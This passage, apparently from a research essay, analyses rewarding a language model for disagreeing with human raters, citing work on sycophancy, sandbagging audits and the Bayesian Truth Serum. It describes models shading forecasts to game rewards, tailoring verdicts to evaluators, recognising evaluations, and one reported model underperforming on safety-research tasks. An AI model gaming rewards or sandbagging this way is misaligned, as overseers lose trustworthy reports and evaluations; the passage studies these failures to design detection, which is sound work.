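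Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, showed how this kind of exaggeration arises in a model of a manager who makes a series of investment decisions. At first the manager exaggerates his own information to look like a fast learner. Later he becomes too conservative and won't change his investments when new information arrives, because a large correction would suggest that his earlier information was poor. The result depends only on what others infer about his competence, so it doesn't require a pay scheme that favours risk.

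The manager has no one in particular to contradict, but the decision makers in *Anti-herding and strategic consultation* (Levy, 2004) know the public information or hear other people's recommendations. Those who care about their reputation contradict both too often, and some avoid consulting advisers even when advice is free. Advisers who care only about the outcome expect this and bias their recommendations. In the moral case, the model's prediction of the raters' verdicts corresponds to the public information. If raters learned that a model was being trained to contradict them, they might also start to overstate their verdicts.

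Competition can add to the pressure to disagree. In *Herding and anti-herding*, Effinger and Polborn (2001) consider two experts who speak in turn, and assume that an expert is most valuable when they are the only smart one. If that extra value is large enough, the second expert contradicts the first to stand out. But Levy (2000) obtained excessive contradiction without any tournament or competition in an earlier working paper, *Strategic consultation in the presence of career concerns*. So a developer who trains a single model can't assume that its disagreements are honest just because it has no rivals.

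These results are theoretical, and theories in the same field also explain excessive conformity. In Effinger and Polborn's model, the second expert may copy the first when being the only smart expert is worth little extra. Wanting to look able can therefore lead experts to agree too much or disagree too much, depending on what observers value. A gap reward pushes toward disagreement because that is what the developer rewards.

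### Forecasters who were right about a big surprise

A few striking successes may not help a developer tell real insight from exaggeration. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, found that they did not do so among professional economists. They used the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasts, in which about 50 economists predict inflation, unemployment and similar figures. According to Keohane (2011), in *That guy who called the big one?*, they took predictions from July 2002 to July 2005 and defined an outcome as extreme if it was 20% above or below the average prediction. They then compared each economist's record on extreme outcomes with their overall accuracy.

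Economists with better records on extreme outcomes had worse records in general. Denrell (2013) reports in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that the analyst who correctly predicted six unusual events, more than anyone else, missed the actual figures by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, raised his growth and inflation forecasts for 2005 after visiting a company that couldn't meet the demand for its $250 jeans. He was right and came first in the survey, but he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two preceding periods.

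This happens because people who overreact to weak signals make extreme predictions more often, so they also correctly predict extreme events more often. Suppose that 5 quarters in 100 bring a shock. A careful forecaster predicts a shock twice and is right once. A forecaster who overreacts predicts 30 shocks and is right about three. The second forecaster has three times as many memorable successes but is wrong in 29 quarters, while the first is wrong in 5. Christina Fang warns in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* that "forecaster of the year" awards may go to "a procession of cranks".

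The 41.5% figure describes one person, and the survey covers only three years. However, *Predicting the Next Big Thing* also derives the result from a formal model and finds it in two laboratory experiments. Denrell chose the *Journal*'s forecasts because he thought the economists had no incentive to be optimistic, unlike television pundits, who need an audience. He may have underestimated their incentives, since the survey ranked them and first place brought Sohn headlines. If Denrell is right, though, selecting models by their boldest successes would favour poor judges even if none of them were exaggerating for a reward.

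Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017) point out in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that judging forecasters only on extreme events tends to discredit skilful ones when outcomes are noisy. In economics, anyone can correct this by checking a forecaster's whole record against measured outcomes such as inflation. Moral verdicts have no comparable measurement. If a model condemns forty accepted practices and public opinion later turns against two of them, people may remember those two, and nobody can score the other thirty-eight with the same confidence.

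### Language models trained to disagree

Training against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user whatever the facts, is closer to the gap reward because it penalizes a language model for agreeing. It differs in that the model disagrees with a user in the conversation and the questions have right answers, which let researchers see when the model has learned to disagree too much.

Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran such a check in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, using three models with about 7 billion parameters each. They took 1,000 cases in which a model had answered wrongly, added a remark from a user who suggested the right answer but was "not sure", and counted how often the model accepted the suggestion. After fine-tuning on synthetic data that promotes disagreement with false claims, Llama 2 accepted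 35.2% of these correct suggestions, Mistral 27.4% and Qwen 2.5 46.7%. The comparison doesn't include the plain models before fine-tuning, but untuned models instructed to think step by step accepted between 60.9% and 75.2%.

The fine-tuned models weren't good at rejecting false suggestions either. When the question contained a false claim, fine-tuning raised Qwen's accuracy from 11.5% to only 21.6%, far below the 56.7% it reached without the claim. The fine-tuned Qwen rejected more than half of the correct suggestions and still accepted many wrong ones.

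Beigi and colleagues' own method, SMART, did much better. It searches through many lines of reasoning and rewards both a correct final answer and each step that reduces uncertainty about the correct answer. With this training, Qwen reached 50.3% accuracy against false claims and accepted 79.6% of the correct suggestions. A model can therefore learn to resist false claims while still accepting most correct suggestions, but SMART's rewards depend on knowing the correct answer.

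In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) separate two reasons for a model to change its answer. Unsupported yielding is dropping a correct answer because a user pushes back without evidence, and rational updating is correcting a wrong answer after reading relevant evidence. They trained four open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, to prefer replies that kept a correct answer under pressure, and measured both behaviours on four sets of questions.

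On a fact-checking set, this training lowered Llama 3.1's rate of unsupported yielding by 32.9 percentage points. The rate at which the model corrected its mistakes also fell, by 53.7 points when the evidence came as a reference note and by 48.9 when the same evidence came as the user's own claim. On a set of numerical problems, the correction rate fell by 18.3 points with the note and 53.2 with the user's claim, so there the model seems to have learned to distrust the speaker more than the content. A gap reward could similarly teach a model to discount a good moral consideration because most raters are likely to share it.

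Training against pressure reduced yielding on all twelve combinations of model and question set for the two Llama models and Gemma 3, but harmed updating on nine of them. When Llama 3.1 answered questions about lesser-known people and things, the training reduced yielding by 41.9 points and also made the model better at using evidence. Qwen3, which seldom yielded before training, yielded more afterwards on all four question sets.

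Ma and colleagues also looked inside the models for an explanation. On one set of questions, they listed the 50 neurons that contributed most to yielding and the 50 that contributed most to updating. Depending on the model, 32 to 45 neurons appeared on both lists. If a model uses many of the same neurons to change its answer for good and bad reasons, training that weakens those neurons will affect both kinds of change.

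### Why balanced training needs an answer key

One remedy is to include each training question twice, once with a user who suggests the correct answer and once with a user who suggests a wrong one. A model that always agrees or always disagrees is then right only half the time. To do better, it has to decide whether to agree based on what the user suggests.

The closest published test is the joint training by Ma and colleagues, which mixes examples of resisting pressure with examples of accepting evidence. On the fact-checking set, joint training cut Llama 3.1's yielding to pressure by 26.4 points and slightly improved its updating on evidence, rather than cutting that updating by half or more. But in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, joint training did not improve both behaviours. Balanced examples help, at least for these small models, but do not reliably remove the trade-off.

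Building the pairs requires knowing which suggestion is correct. Contested moral cases have no agreed answer, so nobody can label one version "agree" and the other "disagree". A developer could still require the model to side with the raters in half of all cases, but the model could meet that quota by contradicting them on every second case, whatever the case is about. The quota would also be a guess, since nobody knows how often the raters are wrong.

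Developers could build pairs from settled moral questions and hope that the lesson carries over. The pairs could include cases where nearly everyone today is right and cases where a past majority is now agreed to have been wrong. The evidence on such transfer from sycophancy research is discouraging. Beigi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 to reject false claims in a question, then tested whether it would keep its correct answers when a user challenged them. Its accuracy under these challenges was 8.2%, compared with 12.4% without the fine-tuning. Truth serums offer a different approach to sycophancy that needs no answer key.

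### Contrarian, overconfident and tailored verdicts

A reward for disagreement can distort a verdict in more than one way. Under blanket contrarianism, a model that expects 30% of raters to condemn an act will condemn it because most raters won't. The inverted mirror model in the previous section does this. Levy's careerists do it to some extent, although they still use their own information.

In other cases the disagreement is real but the model exaggerates it. Its sincere verdict might be 0.6, so it leans towards "wrong" while expecting most raters not to, but it reports 0.95. Prendergast and Stole's manager exaggerates in a similar way. The exaggeration leaves the yes/no gap at 1 but widens the graded gap from 0.3 to 0.65. It doesn't mislead someone who reads only the direction of the verdict, but someone who uses the number to decide whether to overrule a human will treat a hesitant objection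 as a near certainty.

Developers who notice these distortions may ask a panel of thoughtful evaluators to read each verdict and its reasons. The model would receive the gap bonus only when the panel found the disagreement insightful. This would stop crude contrarianism, since no sensible panel would praise a defence of cruelty, but the model could then earn the bonus by predicting what the panel would find insightful.

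Suppose a model expects 20% of raters to condemn buying meat from a factory farm, and 20% to condemn telling a dying author that a dull novel was good. If it condemns either act and forecasts honestly, the gap is 0.8, worth 0.16 when λ, the weight on the gap, is 0.2. The model also predicts a 70% chance that the panel would find condemning the purchase insightful, and a 10% chance that it would find condemning the lie insightful. The expected bonus is then 0.112 for condemning the purchase and 0.016 for condemning the lie. A mirror model with no view on either act could condemn the purchase and, given even a small reward for agreement elsewhere, accept the lie.

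The resulting model would still be a mirror model, with the panel as its evaluators. It would look discerning, because it would disagree with the raters on some cases and agree on others, and would give reasons that educated people respect. But its gap would only show where the panel and the raters differ, and a developer could have measured that more cheaply by asking the panel to rate the same cases.

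The tailored verdicts can still be excellent if the panel has excellent moral judgment and the model predicts it well. Many users would then be better off with that model than with one that copies the average rater. But the developer would have no evidence from these verdicts that the model's judgment goes beyond the panel's own.

People can recognise a good argument that they would never have thought of, just as a student can check a proof without being able to find it. A panel might therefore, in some cases, reward moral insights that none of its members had, which is the best reason to have it read arguments instead of just recording its opinions. But a moral argument often depends on a premise that merely seems plausible, whereas each step of a proof either works or fails. Training would favour any argument that the panel finds convincing, even if it has a flaw that the panel regularly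 misses.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a mathematical account of how a taste in the evaluators becomes a habit in the model. They study agreement with false beliefs, but their main theorem covers any measurable behaviour, including dissent. Let p be the share of a model's replies to a case that dissent before training. Let Δ be the average reward of those replies minus the average reward of the rest. Under light optimisation of strength β, the share of dissenting replies changes by about

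β × p(1 − p) × Δ.

Dissent therefore becomes more common where evaluators prefer it (Δ above 0) and less common where they don't, whatever the merits of the case. With β = 1 and Δ = 0.4, the dissent rate rises by about 10 percentage points if it started at 50%, but by less than one point if it started at 2%. So evaluators' preferences should have the most influence on cases where the model's replies were almost evenly split, which are likely to include many contested ones.

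Shapira and colleagues conclude that the effect effectively disappears when the original model is confident. This protection weakens as optimisation increases. If all dissenting replies earn 0.4 more than the others and β is 10, the odds of dissent rise by a factor of about 55, raising dissent from 2% to roughly 53%. Choosing the best-scoring of many replies, without any training, amplifies a favoured behaviour in a similar way. Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty just large enough to keep agreement from rising above its original level. An equivalent penalty on dissent would work against the gap reward, which is meant to increase dissent.

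### When the reward brings out sincere dissent

Defenders of a gap reward can reply that some of the new disagreement will be sincere. Earlier training for human approval may have taught a model to hide its own verdict, and rewarding disagreement could undo that. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) provides evidence that models hide something similar on factual questions.

Across twelve open models, Pandey found a small set of attention heads, components that move information between words, that carried a signal for false statements. The same heads carried this signal both when the model assessed a statement on its own and when it agreed with a user who asserted it. Disabling them in the roughly 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 raised its rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81% but barely changed its accuracy at judging facts, which went from 69% to 70%. Meta's later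 post-training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model cut sycophancy tenfold, but the shared heads remained. These results suggest that how often a model defers to users can change without a change in its internal signal for false statements.

A gap reward might then bring out moral disagreements that were already there. But Pandey found that on questions with no factual answer, agreement with opinions used many of the same heads as factual errors, while the signal's direction was almost unrelated. A detector built on false statements about geography therefore may not reveal whether a moral verdict is sincere.

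Even if the reply is correct, sincere disagreement may become harder to find. Suppose a model sincerely disagrees with the raters on 10 of 100 cases but says so on only 4. After training on the gap, it contradicts the raters on all 10, and on 40 of the cases where it actually agrees with them. The model now voices more than twice as much sincere disagreement, but only 20% of the disagreement it voices is sincere, down from 100%.

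A developer can separate some of these cases by changing a fact in a way that clearly makes the act easier or harder to excuse. In the diary case from the first section, suppose the model expects 55% of raters to condemn the brother. The developer then adds that his sister has missed two days of work without calling, and the expected share falls to 45%. People can disagree about whether reading the diary is wrong and still agree that this fact makes it easier to excuse, so a sincere judge's verdict should fall or stay the same. A fully contrarian verdict rises from 0 to 1 because the expected majority has switched sides. The test requires agreement only about the added fact, so the developer doesn't need to know the correct verdict on the case.

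Exaggerated confidence can pass that test, since a verdict may fall from 0.95 to 0.90 and still be far too strong. Comparing the trained model with a copy saved before training with the gap reward began is more useful here. If the copy gives 0.6 and the trained model gives 0.95 for the same reasons, the reward probably caused the increase. The comparison isn't decisive, because approval training may have kept the copy's verdict too close to the raters'.

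Tailored verdicts are the hardest to detect, because a good panel would also expect the new fact to count in the brother's favour. A developer could train two copies of the model with panels of different tastes, such as academic philosophers and religious ministers, and compare their verdicts. If the copies reach opposite verdicts on an act, the panels' tastes probably explain at least one of them. The disagreement may be the model's own if both copies contradict the raters in the same way, but the two panels may also share a taste that the raters don't have.

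## Understated forecasts of the raters, and how to catch them

A model can also widen its gap without changing its verdict, by understating how many raters will agree with it. Suppose a teacher raises a failing student's grade so that he can keep his scholarship. A model gives a verdict of 0.9, firmly "wrong", and its best estimate is that 55% of raters will agree. If it reports 45% instead, the graded gap grows from 0.35 to 0.45 and the yes/no gap changes from 0 to 1. Someone who reads only the verdicts would not see the understatement.

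A poll would show that the forecast was too low, but it wouldn't show why. The possible reasons call for different repairs.

### Shading, lost skill and honest mistakes

The model may be shading its forecast, which means it still expects 55% but reports 45% because the lower number earns more reward. Training may instead have made it worse at forecasting, so that it now expects 45%. Or it may never have been able to forecast the raters accurately.

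Researchers make a similar distinction for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) separates it from ordinary failure by its dependence on context, because a sandbagging model has the ability but shows less of it under evaluation. By that standard, a model is shading if it forecasts better when the gap isn't rewarded, whereas a model that has lost the skill forecasts badly in every context.

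Training for other purposes seems to damage this skill. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary chat models with models trained to reason with rewards for checkable answers, as in mathematics. Both kinds predicted what share of people would apply a label such as "hate speech" to a text. On texts where people were strongly divided, the reasoning models predicted better in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons. Reasoning itself was probably not the cause, since step-by-step reasoning usually helped the ordinary models. In most of the examples the researchers read closely, the reasoning models predicted as if everyone would apply the labelling guidelines in the same way. A gap reward might do similar damage, since it also favours definite verdicts, but nobody has tested that.

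Honest forecasting errors can also look like shading. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found that models consistently overestimate the share of a group that holds its main opinion. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) found that models often underestimate how opposed people's ratings of offensive language are. If a model dissents from a majority of 60% but sincerely believes the majority is 75%, its gap is 0.15 too wide.

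Shading may also make the model worse at forecasting over a long training run. If a model reports 45% every time it expects 55%, nothing in the gap reward preserves the more accurate expectation. After enough updates the model may come to expect 45%, which leaves the gap as wide as before but no better forecast to recover.

### What tests of underperformance have found

Experiments on sandbagging suggest that it is hard to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests, and a second team tried to identify those two. At first the second team classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one underperformer and wrongly flagging all three harmless models. When it could also train the models, it classified two correctly. With so few models and only one team of investigators,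 the experiment can't give a general detection rate.

Removing underperformance was easier. Training on one correct demonstration restored full performance in both underperforming models, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* describes a later study in which fine-tuning on ten verified answers recovered 83 to 99% of performance.

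The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* warns that such training may be impractical for open-ended tasks, where nobody can easily demonstrate a perfect answer. Contested moral verdicts have that problem, but a developer can find the right answer to a forecast by polling the raters. The developer could then fine-tune a copy of the model on ten polled cases and test it on others. If the copy's accuracy recovers immediately, the model probably still had the skill, since a model that had lost it should need many more examples. This is an inference from tests on subjects such as mathematics and science, and small gains call for caution because harmless models improved too.

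Asking the model directly is less useful. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked ordinary models 11 yes/no questions about sandbagging. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct falsely admitted to it on three questions and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on six, while three other models answered all 11 correctly.

Even when a model clearly underperforms, its motive may be unknown. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the blogger thezvi quotes an OpenAI test of its model GPT-6 Astra on matched coding tasks. The model completed about 10% of the hidden grading items when the prompt framed the task as safety research, and about 16% when it framed the task as capabilities work. The post also quotes Marcus Williams, who said there was no evidence of strategy and that the model may find such tasks dubious without wanting to refuse them outright.

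The same design would work for forecasts. A developer could ask the model for the rater share once as a plain survey question and once as part of a gap measurement, then compare the answers. The difference estimates how much the model shades its forecast, whatever its motive. But a model that shades out of habit may do so under both framings, which would make the difference zero.

### Scoring forecasts against real raters

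The most direct remedy is to poll raters on randomly chosen cases and penalise the model's errors there. The earlier result, that the highest-reward forecast lies λ/2 from what the model actually expects, gave the squared error a weight of 1. With a weight of w, the distance is λ/(2w). At λ = 0.2, raising the weight from 1 to 10 reduces the distance from 0.10 to 0.01. The distance never reaches zero, because a small enough distortion always adds more to the disagreement reward than to the error penalty.

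Polling only some cases weakens the penalty. If the developer polls a fraction a of cases, the average weight is aw, and the shading that maximizes reward becomes λ/(2aw). With λ = 0.2, w = 1 and a = 0.1, that shading is 1, so the model in the scholarship case would do best to forecast that nobody will call the act wrong. Multiplying the penalty by ten on the polled cases brings the shading back to 0.10.

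The developer can instead save money by using fewer raters per case. If n raters judge a case, chance variation in the poll adds r(1 − r)/n to the average squared error. That amount doesn't depend on the model's forecast, so the best forecast stays the same even with one randomly chosen rater per case. But small polls make the reward noisier, which slows learning.

Under the yes/no gap, a heavier penalty reduces the number of cases worth shading. With a bonus of B and a penalty weight of w, shading increases the model's reward only when its sincere expectation is within √(B/w) of an even split. If B is 0.01, raising w from 1 to 10 narrows that distance from 0.10 to about 0.03, so shading still increases the reward in the most evenly divided cases.

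The model must also be unable to tell which cases the developer will poll. Anthropic says in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. OpenAI reports more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The simplest precaution is to collect both answers on every case before drawing the cases to poll. The draw has to cover all kinds of case, because if the developer polls only short or inoffensive ones, training can produce honest forecasts on those and understated forecasts elsewhere.

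Scoring the forecast also keeps rewarding the forecasting skill that gap training might otherwise weaken. It doesn't improve the model's own verdict, because an extreme verdict still earns the most reward however large w is.

### Taking the forecast out of the gap

The model gains nothing by understating its forecast if the developer measures the gap from the polled rater share r instead, as |v − r|. The developer can still ask for a forecast and score it separately. An honest forecast then scores highest, because the forecast doesn't affect any other part of the reward. Measuring from r also keeps the model's mistakes about the raters from widening the gap.

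However, the developer loses the evidence that the model predicted the disagreement. Suppose a model condemns an act with a verdict of 0.9 and forecasts that 85% of raters will also condemn it, but only 30% do. The polled gap is 0.6, even though the model predicted that most raters would agree with it. A mirror model that predicts raters poorly would look independent for the same reason. This method also still rewards extreme verdicts.

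Polling every case is expensive, so a developer might train a separate model to forecast the raters. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of methods for modelling disagreement, describes systems such as Jury Learning, which predicts individual votes from the text and the raters' characteristics and can assemble juries of different compositions. Ni and colleagues fine-tuned small language models on human votes and tested them on five sets of strongly divided items. On four sets, the small models beat the best setup of any large model. For preferences between chatbot replies, the best small model had an average error of 0.09, against 0.18 for the best large one. On hate speech the small models did worse, at 0.25 against 0.17. Fine-tuning them also takes thousands of items with several votes each. None of the five sets consisted of moral verdicts.

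With a separate forecaster, the gap between the model's verdict and the predicted human verdict reflects the forecaster's errors instead of the model's own forecasting errors. If the forecaster predicts that 30% of people will condemn an act and 60% actually do, a model that condemns the act is rewarded for a wide gap even though it agrees with most people. Training will favour such verdicts wherever the forecaster is wrong in this way, so the developer has to keep checking the forecaster against new polls.

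Averaging the forecasts of several large models removes less error than one might hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models acting as judges. Ten judges with that correlation carry about as much information as

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

independent ones. If forecasting errors behave in the same way and each model's error has a standard deviation of 0.15, the error of the average has a standard deviation of about 0.08, compared with 0.05 for independent forecasters. Using models from different companies may not help much, because the dependence was even stronger among the accurate frontier judges, including those from different providers. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted examples to identify shared mistakes, and polled cases could serve that purpose.

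### Accuracy as an entry condition

A compromise is to measure the gap from the polled share but count it only if the model's own forecast was accurate enough, for example within 0.1 of r. The model that forecast 85% when the true share was 30% would then get no credit for its dissent, while a model that forecast 35% would get full credit and couldn't increase it by lowering its forecast. But an accurate forecast doesn't rule out an obfuscated human simulator, a model that reaches its verdicts by predicting people and hides this.

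The poll has to be large enough that an accurate forecast rarely exceeds the limit by chance. On an evenly split case, a perfect forecast of 0.5 would differ from the poll result by more than a limit of 0.1 about 23% of the time with 25 raters, and less than 4% of the time with 100.

The condition also removes the most interesting cases. On the strongly divided items in the experiments by Ni and colleagues, even the best setups of the large models had average errors of 0.16 to 0.18. A limit of 0.1 would exclude many such items, and the rest would tend to be those whose split is easiest to predict. A looser limit would keep more of them, but meeting it would be weaker evidence that the model knew what the raters would say.

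If developers average only over the gaps that count, a model can also raise its average by forecasting badly on cases where it has no gap, because those cases are then excluded. Suppose a model has a gap of 0.6 on ten cases and no gap on ten others. Its average is 0.3, but excluding the cases without a gap raises it to 0.6. Dividing by all twenty cases removes that incentive, because an excluded case then counts as zero.

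If a developer adds the limit but still uses the model's own forecast to calculate the gap, the model is rewarded for understating agreement as far as the limit allows. In the scholarship case, if 55% of raters condemn the teacher, a forecast of 0.45 still qualifies and earns the wider gap. Forecasts should then pile up just inside the limit, on the side that understates agreement. Suppose 30 forecasts lie within 0.02 of the limit on either side, and 24 of those understate agreement. If errors were equally likely in both directions, so many understatements would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. This count is useful even when the gap uses the polled share, because a pile-up there would suggest that another part of training rewards low forecasts.

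### Separate sessions for the two answers

If a model gives its own verdict and then its forecast of the raters in one conversation, it can adjust the forecast to fit the verdict. Asking for the two in separate sessions prevents this and keeps the arguments for or against the verdict out of the forecasting prompt.

Such arguments can change a forecast even when no reward depends on it. In *People will agree what I think*, Choi, Hong and Kim (2024) tested models for false consensus, the tendency to overestimate how many people agree with oneself. They told models that they had chosen one of two options in a story and asked how many people would choose the same. In a supermarket story where the choice was whether to sign, Claude 3's estimate of how many people would sign was 25.5 percentage points higher when it had supposedly chosen to sign. When the prompt included reasoning against the assigned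 choice, the estimate was instead 29.5 points lower. A model that weighs objections to its verdict just before forecasting could therefore understate agreement without any shading.

Using separate sessions doesn't keep the two answers independent after training, because the same model weights produce both. The model tends to give the same verdict on the scholarship case each time, so its forecast can move away from that verdict without the model seeing it. If training rewards the two sessions as a pair, lower forecasts get more reward on cases the model usually condemns, and the model learns to produce them from the case description alone.

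A stricter arrangement would also separate the rewards, rewarding the forecasting session only for accuracy and the verdict session for the gap. This removes the direct reward for understating the forecast. Habits could still spread from one session to the other through the shared weights. The incentive would also return if a developer saved several versions of the model and kept the one with the widest gap.

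### Testing which way the errors lean

The polled cases allow a simple test for shading, which nobody appears to have tried on this problem. For each case, the test subtracts the share of raters the model forecast would agree with its verdict from the share who did agree. In the scholarship case, if 56% condemn the teacher and the model forecast 45%, the difference is 0.11. The average difference over many cases is the lean. It should be near zero if the errors are balanced, and positive if the model systematically understates agreement with itself.

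The reasoning resembles that of symptom validity tests in clinical neuropsychology, which *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) adapts to language models. On a test with two options per question, someone who doesn't know the answers will get about half right by guessing. Someone who scores well below half must know the answers and be avoiding them. But when researchers prompted small language models to underperform, the models favoured certain answer positions and did not systematically avoid the right answers. So a lean in a model's forecasts would be stronger evidence that it is shading them than the absence of a lean would be that it is forecasting honestly.

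If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.15, the average over 81 independent cases has a standard error of 0.15/√81, or about 0.017. A lean of 0.05 is then three standard errors from zero, which chance alone would rarely produce. Detecting a lean of 0.10 as clearly would take 21 cases, and a lean of 0.01 would take 2,025. A model that shades one case in ten by 0.10 also has an average lean of 0.01, so under a yes/no gap the developer should separately test the cases where the poll found a nearly even split.

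The cases must be independent, because five rewordings of the scholarship case provide little more evidence than one. Dillion and colleagues similarly tested whether models' predictions of people's answers were too high or too low. On family values, GPT-4.1's predicted averages were 0.07 points too high across 1,151 pairs of country and question, nearly four standard errors from zero. But those pairs came from only 36 questions, and the worldwide averages for those questions showed no detectable bias.

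The developer should also not run the test only on cases that show a gap. Suppose raters are evenly split on every case, the model always says "wrong", and its honest forecasts scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.15. A yes/no gap appears only where the forecast falls below 0.5, and on those cases the model understates agreement by 0.12 on average without any shading. The developer should instead include every polled case with a firm verdict, say at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. Lukewarm verdicts make the test harder to interpret because a higher forecast can widen the graded gap, as it does when v is 0.6 and the model expects 90% of raters to condemn the act.

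Splitting the cases by whether the model sides with the polled majority helps to separate shading from other errors.

| Source of error | Model sides with the majority | Model dissents from the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Shading | Agreement understated | Agreement understated |
| Overestimating the majority | Agreement overstated | Agreement understated |
| False consensus | Agreement overstated | Agreement overstated |
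| Forecasts too close to an even split | Agreement understated | Agreement overstated |

A model that often dissents and overestimates majorities will therefore show an overall lean that looks like shading, but the lean will reverse in cases where the model agrees with most people.

False consensus is a bigger problem because it can cancel shading in both columns. In the four stories that Choi and colleagues used, people who had chosen an option gave estimates of how many others would choose it that were 17 to 22 percentage points higher than the estimates of people who had not. For the four models, the difference ranged from 0 to 40.5 points. If a 20-point difference comes equally from both sides, each side overstates agreement with itself by 0.10, which would completely hide the 0.10 shading that the gap reward favours at λ = 0.2 and w = 1.

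A developer can look for hidden shading by running the same test on a copy of the model saved before gap training. Suppose the copy overstates agreement by 0.10 and the trained model has no lean. The trained model passes the test when checked alone, but its forecasts have moved by 0.10 in the direction that earns more reward. Both versions need the same prompt and the same opportunity to reason, since step-by-step reasoning cut GPT-4's false consensus from 20 points to 0.3 in one of Choi and colleagues' stories. If training changed how much the model reasons before it forecasts, that change may explain part of the movement.

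## Paying for answers that are more common than predicted

Polling the raters can keep a model's forecasts nearly honest, but it can't score the verdicts. The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Dražen Prelec of MIT published in 2004, scores answers and predictions together without an answer key. Many people answer the same question and predict how the others will answer, and answers that turn out more common than the group predicted receive higher scores. MIT's page about this research, *Bayesian Truth Serum*, lists projects on artistic judgments, chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasting.

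The truth serum and the gap reward both reward a difference between answers and predictions. A model earns the gap reward by expecting people to disagree with it, whereas a person earns the truth serum's reward when more of the group agrees with them than the group expected.

### How the truth serum pays for honesty

Each respondent's payment has two parts. Let a be the share of the group that gave the same answer as the respondent, and let g be the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. (The geometric mean of 64 numbers is the 64th root of their product.) The respondent's information score is

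ln(a / g).

It is positive when the answer is more common than the group predicted and negative when it is less common. If the respondent predicted a share of y, the prediction score is

a ln(y / a) + (1 − a) ln((1 − y) / (1 − a)).

The prediction score is a proper scoring rule applied to the group's actual answers. It is zero when the prediction is exactly right and negative otherwise. The standard version gives the two parts of the total score equal weight, which makes the scores across the whole group add up to zero.

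Honest answers earn more because a person's own opinion is evidence about what others think. Suppose the members of a large group know that either 70% or 30% of them privately think an act is wrong, and initially consider both equally likely. Someone who thinks it is wrong should then consider 70% more likely, since that opinion is more common in that case. This person expects 58% of the group to say "wrong", while someone with the opposite opinion expects 42%.

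If everyone is honest and the true share is 70%, "wrong" earns an information score of about 0.28 and "not wrong" earns about −0.43. If the true share is 30%, the two scores swap. A person who thinks the act is wrong puts a 70% chance on the true share being 70%, so their expected score is about 0.07 if they answer honestly and about −0.22 if they lie.

The argument holds only if the respondents start from the same beliefs about how opinion might divide and their opinions are independent once that division is fixed. People with different opinions must also form different beliefs about the group, the other respondents must answer honestly, and the group must be large.

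*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) recounts two situations in which Prelec found that the advantage of honesty shrinks towards zero. The first is when everyone already knows how opinion divides, for example from reading the same poll, so a person's own opinion tells them nothing more about the group. The second is when people give the same answer for different reasons, because they may then expect different numbers of people to agree with them. For example, one rater may condemn the brother who reads his sister's diary because it invades her privacy, and another because he could have asked her first.

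Even when all the conditions hold, the truth serum rewards sincerity rather than correctness. If most of a group sincerely believes something false, its members earn the most by reporting that belief.

In 2017, Prelec, Seung and McCoy used the same comparison to choose an answer. Their "surprisingly popular" rule picks the option that is more common than the crowd predicts, even if only a minority chose it. Suppose people are asked whether Sucre is the capital of Bolivia. The correct answer is yes, but only 35% say so, because the rest think of La Paz. Those who know about Sucre also know that many people don't, and predict that 30% will say yes. The others predict 10%. The average prediction is 17%, which is less than the actual 35%, so the rule picks "yes" over the majority's answer.

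The rule works in this case because people who know the right answer also know about the common mistake. A minority with an unusual moral view can produce the same pattern without being right. Suppose 10% of raters belong to a religious community that forbids eating onions, and they predict that 5% of raters will call it wrong. Everyone else predicts 1%, so the average prediction is 1.4%. Because 10% is higher than that, the rule would pick "wrong" as the correct answer, although the gap is only evidence that few people had heard of the view.

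### One respondent among many

Each respondent to the truth serum has very little influence over the benchmark. Suppose 64 respondents all predict that 40% will answer "wrong", and about 60% do. Someone who answered "wrong" gets an information score of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and a prediction score of about −0.08.

If this person had predicted 10% instead, the geometric mean would have fallen only slightly. The information score would have risen by

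(1/64) × ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.02,

while the prediction score would have fallen by 0.67, to −0.75. Under the gap reward, the model's own forecast is the whole benchmark, so lowering it from 0.4 to 0.1 widens the gap by the full 0.3.

Mytsyk and colleagues prove that the standard version removes even the small remaining incentive when the other respondents are honest. A respondent's own answer counts towards the share they are predicting, so the prediction score slightly rewards predicting more agreement. The information score slightly rewards predicting less, and with equal weights the two incentives cancel exactly for any group size. Under the gap reward, nothing cancels the incentive to shade predictions downward.

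### When all 64 respondents are one model

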